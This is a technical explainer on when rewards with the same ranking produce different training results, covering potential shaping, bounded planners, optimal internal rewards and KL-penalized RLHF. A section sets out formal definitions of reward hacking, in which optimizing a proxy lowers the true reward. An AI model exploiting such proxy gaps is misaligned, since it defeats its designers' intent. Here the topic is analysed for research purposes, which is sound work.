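# How rewards with the same ranking differ under imperfect optimization

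## What it means for two rewards to agree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, a function returns a number, called the reward, for what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that the reward tends to be higher next time. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A language model might receive an estimate of how much a human reader would like each answer it writes.

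Two rewards that put behaviour in the same order can lead to different results when training is imperfect. Textbooks often assume that training finds the behaviour with the highest reward, in which case only the order matters. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. But real training may plan only a few steps ahead, stop after a fixed budget, work from noisy samples, or include a penalty for moving too far from a starting model. How much the results differ depends a good deal on what is being ranked, because two rewards can agree on the order of any two single answers and still disagree about two habits of answering.

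### Policies, returns and proxies

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that transition. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return J(π) is the average return of the runs that π produces.

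A language model that answers questions is a much simpler case. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the model gets one reward at the end. J(π) is then the average reward of the answers, weighted by how often the model gives them.

Designers rarely have a formula for what they want. The true reward (called the "gold" or "ground truth" reward in some papers) would express it exactly, and the proxy is the reward that the training algorithm receives. A typical proxy is a model that predicts human ratings. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a model that already writes passable text. The common measure of how far the new policy, π, has moved from π_ref is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y that π gives. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as π favours answers that π_ref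 seldom gives. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat.

### One prompt, three answers

Most of the argument uses one small example, in which a model can give a poor, fair or excellent answer to a single prompt. The table shows how often the reference policy gives each answer, along with four rewards that a designer might use.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Reward D |
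|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

All four rewards rank excellent above fair and fair above poor, but they don't all rank policies the same way. For example, one policy might always give the fair answer, while a second gives the poor or the excellent answer with equal probability. The two policies tie under A, with an expected reward of 0.5 each, and under D, with 2 each. The second policy does better under B, by 0.5 to 0.1, and the first does better under C, by 0.9 to 0.5.

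With three answers, all such comparisons depend on one number, the probability of an excellent answer at which a gamble between excellent and poor is as good as a guaranteed fair answer. This probability is 0.5 for A and D, 0.1 for B and 0.9 for C. A and D therefore rank every pair of policies the same way, including random mixtures, while B and C each differ from every other reward on some pairs.

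The two policies that tie under A are at different distances from the reference policy. Always giving the fair answer is 0.94 nats away. The coin-toss is 1.86 nats away, because half of its answers are excellent and the reference policy gives an excellent answer only once in a hundred tries. Always giving the excellent answer is 4.61 nats away.

### Three grades of agreement

The weakest kind of agreement is having the same optimal policy. A reward of 0.5 for the poor answer, 0 for the fair one and 1 for the excellent one has the same optimum as A to D, although it ranks poor above fair. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward R₂ keeps the same optimal actions exactly when each state s can be given a number ψ(s), its new value, that meets two conditions. The expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) must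 equal ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before, and must be less than ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action. Nearly everything else about the reward can change. Skalse and Abate also show that, unless the task has a single state and only two actions, some pairs of rewards have the same optimal policies but different policy orders.

Rewards A to D meet a stricter condition, the same answer ranking, which means they agree on which of any two single answers is better. A change to a reward's values that keeps every answer in the same rank is a monotone transformation, and B and C are monotone transformations of A. This condition matters because so much reward data consists of comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives comparisons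 of whole runs as an example of data that reveals only an ordering. Even with unlimited data, a learner that sees only the ordering cannot determine which of the rewards that fit it produced the data. A learner given noise-free comparisons of single answers therefore could not tell A from B or C.

The strictest grade of agreement is the same policy order, which means that for any two policies, including random mixtures, both rewards agree on which has the higher expected return. Only A and D meet it. With one prompt, each grade implies the weaker ones. Always giving a particular answer is itself a policy, so the same policy order implies the same answer ranking, which implies the same optimum.

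When a task has several steps, applying a monotone transformation to each step's reward may not preserve the ranking of whole runs. Suppose one route gives rewards of 3 and then 0, and another gives 2 and then 2. Without discounting, the second route is better, 4 to 3. Squaring every reward keeps the individual values in the same order but makes the first route better, 9 to 8, so the optimal policy changes. In later sections, "answer ranking" means a ranking of complete answers.

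### Changes that leave the policy order alone

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every expected return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step also preserves the ranking in a task that never ends, since every policy gains c/(1 − γ). But it can change the ranking when policies affect how long a run lasts. For example, if we add 1 per step in a maze that ends at the exit, a policy that wanders gains more than one that leaves.

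Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. Give every state a score Φ(s), the potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The designer can use the extra term as a hint, rewarding the system for moving towards states that look promising. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) restates why the hint does no damage. In the discounted sum of the extra terms over a run of T steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last.

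With γ = 0.9, a run through four states with the arbitrary potentials 2, 5, 1 and 0 has the extra terms 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, 0.9 × 1 − 5 = −4.1 and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Discounted, they sum to 2.5 − 3.69 − 0.81 = −2, which is minus the potential of the first state. Any other route between the same two end states also gives −2. In a task that never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the final states need a potential of zero, a condition that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues include in their definition. The policy does not affect where a run starts, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states.

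A constant shift c in an endless task is a special case of potential-based shaping, with the potential set to c/(γ − 1) in every state. This simple form of the guarantee assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that current systems often revise their shaping signals during training, and examines which guarantees still hold when they do.

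The remaining change goes by the name S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. It covers any rewriting of the reward that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)], with S′ drawn from the outcomes of taking a in s.

Suppose each parcel sent has a 0.9 probability of arriving. A reward of 1 for delivery and 0 for loss has the same expected value as a reward of 0.9 for sending, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Rewards for transitions that can never happen can take any value without changing any policy's expected return.

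This equivalence depends on the environment. If the post deteriorates and half the parcels go missing, the delivery reward for sending drops to 0.5 on average, while the flat payment is still 0.9. Sending used to be better than an alternative action worth 0.7 under both rewards, but now it is better only under the flat payment. By contrast, the equivalence between a reward and its shaped version holds under any dynamics. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping is the only term a designer can add with that property. Jenner and colleagues show that shaping is still the only safe addition even if the designer already knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided the actions still allow a choice between next states.

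For one known environment, the list consists of scaling, shaping (which includes constant shifts) and S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate prove that this list is complete, meaning that two rewards have the same policy order exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other. Part of the proof counts dimensions. With two states and two actions, a reward consists of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers. The expected return depends only on how often a policy makes each transition, and the vectors of these frequencies span 3 dimensions. That leaves 5 dimensions in which a reward can change without affecting any policy's expected return. S′-redistribution accounts for 4 of them, and shaping with a potential that averages zero over the starting states accounts for the fifth.

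In the one-prompt example, only scaling and shifting remain on the list. With many prompts, a designer can also add a different constant for each prompt, since the prompt is the starting state and the constant acts like a potential. Scaling the reward differently for each prompt, such as doubling it on one but not another, keeps the best answer to each. But it can change which of two imperfect policies ranks higher when one does well on the first prompt and the other does well on the second.

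### Why the same order means the same J, up to scale and shift

Every change on the list does one of three things to J: multiplies it by a positive number, adds a constant, or leaves it alone. So if two rewards share a policy order, their expected returns must satisfy

J′(π) = cJ(π) + k for every policy π, with c positive

(setting aside rewards under which all policies earn the same).

There is also a direct argument, adapted from a step in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Because the two rewards rank policies in the same order, they share a best policy and a worst policy. Let π_λ be the mixture that chooses once at the start, following the best policy throughout with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the expected return rises linearly from the minimum to the maximum under either reward. Any other policy π therefore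 has the same return as exactly one mixture under J, at λ = α, and exactly one under J′, at λ = β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other. The shared order rules this out, so α = β, and every policy is the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards. It follows that J′ = cJ + k, where c is the range of J′ divided by the range of J, and k aligns the two minimums.

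The argument fails for rewards A and B. Both range from 0 to 1, so if they ranked policies the same way, c would be 1, k would be 0, and the rewards would be identical. Always giving the fair answer ties with a policy that gives the excellent answer some of the time and the poor one otherwise, but the excellent answer's share is 50% under A and 10% under B. If that share is 30%, the policy earns 0.3 under both rewards, which is worse than the fair answer under A and better under B.

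In a task with many steps, a policy without memory can't directly make one choice at the start and stick to it. In a hallway, for example, mixing "always left" with "always right" means picking a direction once and keeping it, whereas averaging their action probabilities means choosing again at every step. The conclusion still holds, because dividing the mixture's discounted visits to each state-action pair by its discounted visits to the state gives a memoryless policy with the same visit counts, and therefore the same expected return.

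The consequence for training is immediate. Gradient ascent adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, the gradient ∇J. If J′ = cJ + k, then ∇J′ = c∇J. The constant k drops out and the direction is the same everywhere, so an exact optimizer follows the same path and merely moves c times as fast. With steps of finite size, dividing the learning rate by c reproduces the same sequence of policies exactly. Any other difference between two rewards with the same policy order has to come from somewhere outside the exact gradient of J:

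- Scale matters as soon as something else in training has a fixed size, such as a step limit or a KL penalty. The exact solution under a KL penalty, the tilted policy, reweights the reference probabilities by the exponential of the reward, so D and A give different results there.
- Noise matters because a sampled gradient contains terms that vanish only on average, and shaping or redistribution can make those terms larger or smaller.
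- Bounded computation matters because a planner or learner that stops short never sees the whole sum in which the potentials cancel.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives an example of bounded computation. Many learners keep a running estimate, the Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout as one without them that starts with Q-values based on the potential. Shaping therefore works like a change to the initial Q-values, which can help or hurt while the learner is still learning.

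Monotone transformations have no such guarantee, even with an exact optimizer. Suppose the model has an adjustable score for each answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient for the score of answer y is then π(y)(r(y) − J(π)), which is the answer's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). The gradients at the reference policy are as follows.

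| Reward | Average under reference policy | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Excellent ÷ fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.205 | −0.123 | 0.115 | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.049 | −0.029 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.361 | −0.217 | 0.210 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.820 | −0.492 | 0.460 | 0.032 | 0.07 |

D's row is four times A's. B and C point in other directions. Under C almost all of the early upward push goes to the fair answer, and under B the excellent answer gets about half as much push as the fair one, in spite of starting at 1%. An optimizer with unlimited time would reach the excellent answer under all four. One that stops along the way would not have the same policy to show for it, and no choice of learning rate would bring B or C onto A's path. (How widely a reward spreads the likely answers, its reward variance, also affects how fast training moves.)

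### Why agreement in order became a standard

Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy reward. They made no assumptions about the path training takes, on the grounds that deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and often ends at a suboptimal policy. They call two rewards hackable if there is a pair of policies where moving from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy cannot lower the true reward.

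Their opening example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. A proxy can also safely ignore some differences in value between rooms. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

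These safe simplifications disappear once policies can be random. Let the robot clean only the attic, and do so with probability one half. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives this 0.5, and gives 0 to a robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else. The true returns are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they have the same policy order or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case; the exact statement is its Corollary 1.)

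This is because J is linear in visit counts. The policies that tie with a given policy under one reward form a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the surfaces for two rewards do not coincide, they cross, and some policies near the crossing are better than the given policy under one reward and worse under the other. The argument holds for any set of policies that contains a small patch with some volume, so it still applies if we consider only policies within some margin of the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor order-equivalent.

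Agreement in policy order thus became the natural benchmark for a safe proxy. Unless one of the rewards expresses no preference, any weaker agreement leaves some way for optimizing the proxy to do harm. Skalse and colleagues admit that this benchmark is severe. Their definition counts behaviour that scores low on the proxy and high on the true reward as a failure, even if training would never encounter it. They note, for example, that a system learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also stress that a hackable pair of rewards is far from certain to lead to hacking.

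Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the condition "clearly too restrictive" and propose another. They call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and uses one of its theorems to show that its corrected proxy is not hackable.

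In the running example, both proxies meet one definition of agreement and fail the other. Let A be the true reward. Under the reference policy, B correlates with A at 0.71 and C at 0.99. The policy that maximizes either proxy always gives the excellent answer, for a true return of 1 against the reference policy's 0.205. Both proxies therefore easily pass the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, but they fail that of Skalse and colleagues. The more lenient definition is practical, since few designers would complain about a proxy that leads to the best answer, but it tests a proxy by the result of complete optimization. Changing from a policy that always gives the fair answer to one that gives the excellent answer 30% of the time and the poor answer 70% of the time raises B from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers A from 0.5 to 0.3. An optimizer that made that change and then stopped would have done harm.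 Whether a real training run does this depends on the optimizer and on where it starts. Separate measures exist for how far apart two rewards are.

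## Agents that cannot plan far enough

A planner that searches only a few steps ahead is the simplest optimizer for which two rewards with the same policy order can lead to different behaviour. Suppose it has an accurate model of its environment. Before each move it scores every available action by the best discounted reward it can collect over the next d steps, takes the action with the highest score, and then plans again from the state it lands in. Written out, the score is

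Q_d(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γ max_a′ Q_{d−1}(S′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0.

The planner does not count rewards beyond step d. Of the changes that preserve the policy order, only potential shaping can affect its choices. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant multiplies every score by that constant, so the scores keep their order. S′-redistribution does not change the expected reward of each action, and the formula uses only that expectation.

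### What a potential does to a short plan

Over d steps the intermediate potentials cancel just as they do over a whole run, which leaves

shaped return = original return over d steps + γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀).

The term γ^d Φ(s_d) vanishes in an endless run but remains when a plan stops at step d. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) calls this term a bias because it makes the shaped return depend on where the run stops. The other term, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every plan that starts from the current state, so it can't affect the choice. A planner that looks d steps ahead on the shaped reward therefore acts exactly like one that looks d steps ahead on the original reward and uses Φ as the value of the last state it reaches.

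The same holds when outcomes are random. Let Q^Φ_d be the d-step score on the original reward, with Φ as the value of the last state. At depth zero, the shaped score and Q^Φ_0(s, a) − Φ(s) are both zero. If the shaped score for d − 1 steps equals Q^Φ_{d−1}(s′, a′) − Φ(s′), substituting it into the formula for d steps cancels the +γΦ(s′) from the shaping term and leaves Q^Φ_d(s, a) − Φ(s). By induction, the identity holds at every depth.

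Chess programs have long searched some number of moves ahead and then applied a rough measure, such as a count of the pieces, to the position at the end of each line. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that every such measure corresponds to a potential, and vice versa. They describe their analysis as closest to that of Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who adapted shaping to learners that build a model of their environment.

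If Φ equals the optimal value of each state (the expected return from that state under the best policy), even a one-step planner acts optimally, because Φ accounts exactly for the return beyond the planner's horizon. If Φ is off by up to ε, the error in the final term for a d-step planner is at most γ^d ε. Planning further ahead reduces this error slowly when γ is close to 1. Ten steps reduce it to 35% of its original size with γ = 0.9, but only to 90% with γ = 0.99.

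### A corridor with a goal at one end

A corridor has states 0, 1 and 2, with a goal to the right of state 2. The agent moves left or right, and moving left in state 0 leaves it where it was. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are V(0) = 0.81, V(1) = 0.9 and V(2) = 1, and the goal has a value of 0 because the run ends there.

The table gives the scores a one-step planner computes under the original reward, the reward shaped with Φ = V, and the reward shaped with Φ = −V.

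| State | Move | Original | Φ = V | Φ = −V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | 0 | −0.081 | +0.081 |
| 0 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Left | 0 | −0.171 | +0.171 |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | −0.190 | +0.190 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under the original reward, both moves tie in state 1. If the planner breaks ties at random, it wanders until it reaches state 2, and takes an average of five steps to get from state 1 to the goal, although the shortest path takes two. With Φ = V, moving right scores 0 and moving left scores 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, so the planner goes straight to the goal. With Φ = −V, moving left scores +0.171, so the planner never reaches the goal. It moves left and then bumps into the wall forever, scoring +0.081 each time.

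All three rewards rank the policies in the same order. Under the reward with Φ = −V, the policy that bumps into the wall has a return of 0.9 from state 1, and the policy that walks to the goal has a return of 1.8. Under the original reward, the returns are 0 and 0.9, so shaping leaves the difference unchanged at 0.9. However, the reward for reaching the goal comes on the second step, so a one-step planner never counts it. Planning three steps ahead is enough to fix this, because the search can then reach the goal from every state.

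### Choosing a reward to suit the agent

If a limited agent can do better with a reward other than the designer's own, then the reward becomes one more thing to tune, like the search depth. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, study this choice, which Singh and others had first posed in 2009 for animals under natural selection. The optimal reward problem is to pick, from some set of candidates, the reward R that maximizes

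E[designer's return | the agent plans or learns with R].

The agent pursues R, which the paper calls the internal reward, but the designer judges the resulting behaviour by the designer's own reward, so R appears only in the condition. If the designer's reward is among the candidates, the best internal reward can't do worse than giving the agent the designer's reward.

Sorg and colleagues compare six types of agent, which differ in the reward they pursue and in how freely the designer can set everything else about them, such as search depth or learning rate.

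| | Settings fixed in advance | Best settings within the bounds | Best settings without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table never hurts, because each move gives the designer more options. A is the conventional agent. The difference between B and C is the performance lost to the agent's bounds when the agent is given the designer's own reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E recovers part of this loss in many environments. Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so their experiments compare A with an approximation of D.

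### Foraging with too little foresight

The first experiment uses a 3 × 3 grid in which walls separate three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The agent observes everything, learns a model of the environment by counting what follows each action, and plans to a fixed depth between 0 and 9. From the worst position, it must search 8 steps ahead to find the next worm. At smaller depths, every action is often tied at zero, as it is for the one-step planner in state 1 of the corridor example.

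The candidate rewards combine the designer's reward with a bonus for actions the agent has not taken recently. The bonus for an action is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that state. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, and returning to it after ten steps earns 0.9, so an agent with no food in range keeps moving to places it has not tried lately. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights on the two terms, then ran the agent for 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials.

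The internal reward gave a large gain, but only at intermediate search depths. At depth 0 the agent acts at random whatever its reward, and from depth 8 onward the designer's reward already produces optimal behaviour. In some cases, an agent with the internal reward did at least as well as one that used the designer's reward and searched two steps deeper.

In the second experiment, the agent plans without a depth limit, but it can't see the worm until it is standing on it, and it keeps no record of where it has already looked. The results, in worms per step, were as follows.

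| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The agent with the designer's reward found about two worms in a run of 200,000 steps, far fewer than it would have found moving at random. It tended to get stuck searching the same place because its model did not record that the place had just been empty. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.989 on recency and 0.147 on food. An agent with this reward found worms at about 65% of the unbounded agent's rate, even though its model predicted the worm's location no better.

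In a later experiment, the agent could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. With the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. A reward that penalized transitions the model predicted badly made the agent take the long way around and raised this to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. Sorg and colleagues also rounded the reward's weights and tested it in a grid with a strong fan instead of the dark room. The agent ate 0.0801 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 with the designer's reward, so the gain did not depend on fine-tuning to one map.

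### Rewards that change the order

These experiments show that a limited agent can benefit from a different reward, which is a broader claim than the corridor supports. They don't isolate the effect of switching between two rewards that order policies alike, because the recency bonus does not preserve the policy order. In the corridor, only the potential changes, and the order stays fixed. With the weights from the second experiment, the food term contributes 0.147 × 0.0745 ≈ 0.011 per step, while an action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.89 from the bonus alone. An agent that toured the corridors and never ate would therefore earn far more internal reward than one that stood still and ate once in a thousand steps, although the designer would prefer the second agent.

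Shaping could not have helped in the second experiment. The leftover term vanishes for a planner with unlimited depth, and the shaping terms cancel under any dynamics, including those of a mistaken model. Any fixed potential defined on the agent's observations would therefore not have changed its plans, so the improvement must have come from some other kind of change.

In their 2011 paper, Sorg and colleagues observe that when limited depth is a planner's only limitation, shaping with a potential equal to the optimal values fully corrects for it, and no other reward can do better. But a designer who knows the optimal values has already solved the task. The recency bonus doesn't require that knowledge, so there is a practical reason to use it even though it changes the policy order and shaping would be enough in principle.

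The advantage of shaping disappears once the planner makes other mistakes. A potential adds the same amount to every route between the same two states, so, unlike a general reward, it can't favour one route over another. Sorg and colleagues tested whether this difference matters on random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits, using a planner that estimates each action's outcome from just two samples. This causes sampling errors at every level of the search, and taking the maximum of noisy estimates pushes the scores upwards. General rewards, adjusted during the run by gradient ascent on the designer's return, beat potentials at every depth tested. With the optimal values as the potential, searching three steps ahead did worse than searching one step ahead, because the potential had already corrected for the limited depth and the extra levels added more sampling error.

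### What happens when the bounds are lifted

Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that a separate internal reward has no benefit for an unbounded agent. Their reasoning is that such an agent can already maximize the designer's return, which implies a tie between agents C and F. The 2010 paper instead describes a tie between E and F, which would mean that the right reward could make up for any bound. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) states the corrected claim as fact. The claim is nearly true by definition, because "unbounded" here means that the designer can choose any rule for turning past observations into actions, and one of those rules gives the best possible behaviour, whichever reward the agent nominally pursues.

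Under the conjecture, the gain need not shrink steadily as an agent improves. In the first experiment, it rose from zero before falling back to zero. Lifting only one bound also doesn't guarantee that the gain disappears. The agent in the second experiment had unlimited planning depth but still gained enormously from a new reward, because it was limited in what it could observe and remember.

The foraging results do not count the computing time needed to find the reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) gave agents a fixed computing time per decision and compared using all of it for planning with using part of it to adjust the reward. On a 5 × 3 foraging grid, adjusting the reward worked better when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning deeper on the designer's reward was better, and at a depth of 11 it was optimal.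 On the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest search setting, yet agents that did it still played better than conventional agents with the same computing time. The amount of computing time at which deeper planning becomes the better choice therefore depends on the task, and the Othello experiments did not reach it.

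### Learners that start with the wrong values

Many agents learn from experience without planning. For them too, shaping matters only because computation is limited, but its effect fades. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values follows from how a Q-learner updates. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards and starts with values Q₀(s, a), while another receives no shaping and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). After each step, a Q-learner moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The first learner's correction includes the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the second's includes the same amount because its estimates contain the potentials. Both make the same correction, so after any shared sequence of experiences their estimates still differ by exactly Φ(s).

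In the corridor, take Φ = V and α = 0.5, and let both learners step left from state 1. The shaped learner's estimate for that move goes from 0 to −0.0855. The other learner's goes from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9) = 0.8145. For both learners, left is now 0.0855 worse than right. Their estimates differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses by the differences between estimates gives both learners the same action probabilities. The usual rules work this way, including always taking the best action and usually taking the best action but occasionally a random one.

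With Φ = −V, a learner that always takes the best-looking action and steps left first never reaches the goal, because its estimate for moving left rises and moving right never looks better. Occasional random actions will eventually get it out, and with enough experience its initial values stop mattering. The one-step planner can't recover like this because it stops calculating after one step at every decision. Still, Wiewiora warns that when initial values are too low, the time a learner takes to first find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic initial values keep that growth polynomial in deterministic environments.

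*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence holds only under "unrealistically strict conditions", because both learners must see the same sequence of samples. This seems too harsh for learners that store a separate value for each state and action. If they choose actions with the same probabilities, they also generate the same experiences with the same probabilities, so their average learning speed is identical. The equivalence has more serious limits. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no choice of initial values reproduces a potential that changes during training, although such a potential still leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora left open what happens when the learner can't represent every state separately, as is the case for any neural network. And a learner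 that plans with a model can benefit from shaping in ways unrelated to initial Q-values, as the corridor shows. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deliberately gives a learner estimates of state values so that it can work with a shorter horizon, and attributes faster learning on a simulated hopping robot to this combination.

An experiment in Sorg's thesis compares reward changes that preserve the policy order with changes that don't, using the same learner. A Q-learner on a 6 × 6 grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid to catch a fish, worth 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and, for each lifetime, found the best constant to add to the designer's reward at every step. Adding a constant preserves the policy order, but with γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.05 per step is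 equivalent to raising every initial value by 5, which makes untried actions look attractive. Sorg also searched over rewards that could give any values to having just eaten a fish, a worm, or neither.

With the best constant, the agent took up fishing only if its lifetime was at least about 40,000 steps. With the best unrestricted reward, it did so with lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, and its total return remained about 450 higher for lifetimes over 40,000. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, which were long enough to learn to fish but too short to benefit from it, the best reward was positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish.

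## Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Search depth and lifetime limit an agent whether or not its designer wants them to. A KL penalty is a limit that designers add on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat models, the proxy is usually a reward model: a network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. It is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. To keep the policy close to familiar answers, the training algorithm maximizes

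J(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the penalty weight β is the price, in reward, of one nat of movement away from the reference policy. Because this price is fixed, the scale of the reward matters even to an exact optimizer.

### The tilted policy

For a single prompt, the objective is an average over answers y of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). To find its maximum, define a new policy by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

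The normalizer Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. When we substitute this into the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted policy π* is the unique solution. *DRPO* (2025) uses the same argument for a reward that favours short answers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that the last formula makes a policy's score on the objective a practical measure of how far training still is from the solution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the result to information theory papers from 1966 and 1975.

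It is often easier to work with the odds between two answers:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

At β = 0.25, an answer that scores 0.5 more than another has its odds multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4.

### What drops out of the solution

The odds between two answers to a prompt depend only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer doesn't change the odds. The constant can differ between prompts, as long as it is added once per answer and not once per word.

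Potential shaping also drops out. If each word counts as a step, the potentials cancel along an answer, as they do along any complete run, again leaving a constant for each prompt.

In tasks with random outcomes, the penalized problem's Q-values use a soft maximum, β ln Σ π_ref(a) exp(Q(s, a)/β), in place of the ordinary maximum over actions. Lowering every Q-value in a state by Φ(s) lowers the soft maximum by exactly Φ(s), so the potentials cancel from one step to the next, as they do under exact planning. Since the values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, normalizing the probabilities leaves the policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove this for an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. They also prove that the resulting policy determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. Scaling the reward can therefore change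 the resulting policy, even though it preserves the policy order.

### Scale and spacing

The table gives the tilted policies for the three-answer example at β = 0.25. The last column scores each policy by reward A, assuming A is the true reward.

| Reward | Poor | Fair | Excellent | KL (nats) | Average of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.149 | 0.715 | 0.136 | 0.58 | 0.493 |
| B | 0.347 | 0.337 | 0.316 | 0.85 | 0.484 |
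| C | 0.039 | 0.926 | 0.035 | 0.74 | 0.498 |
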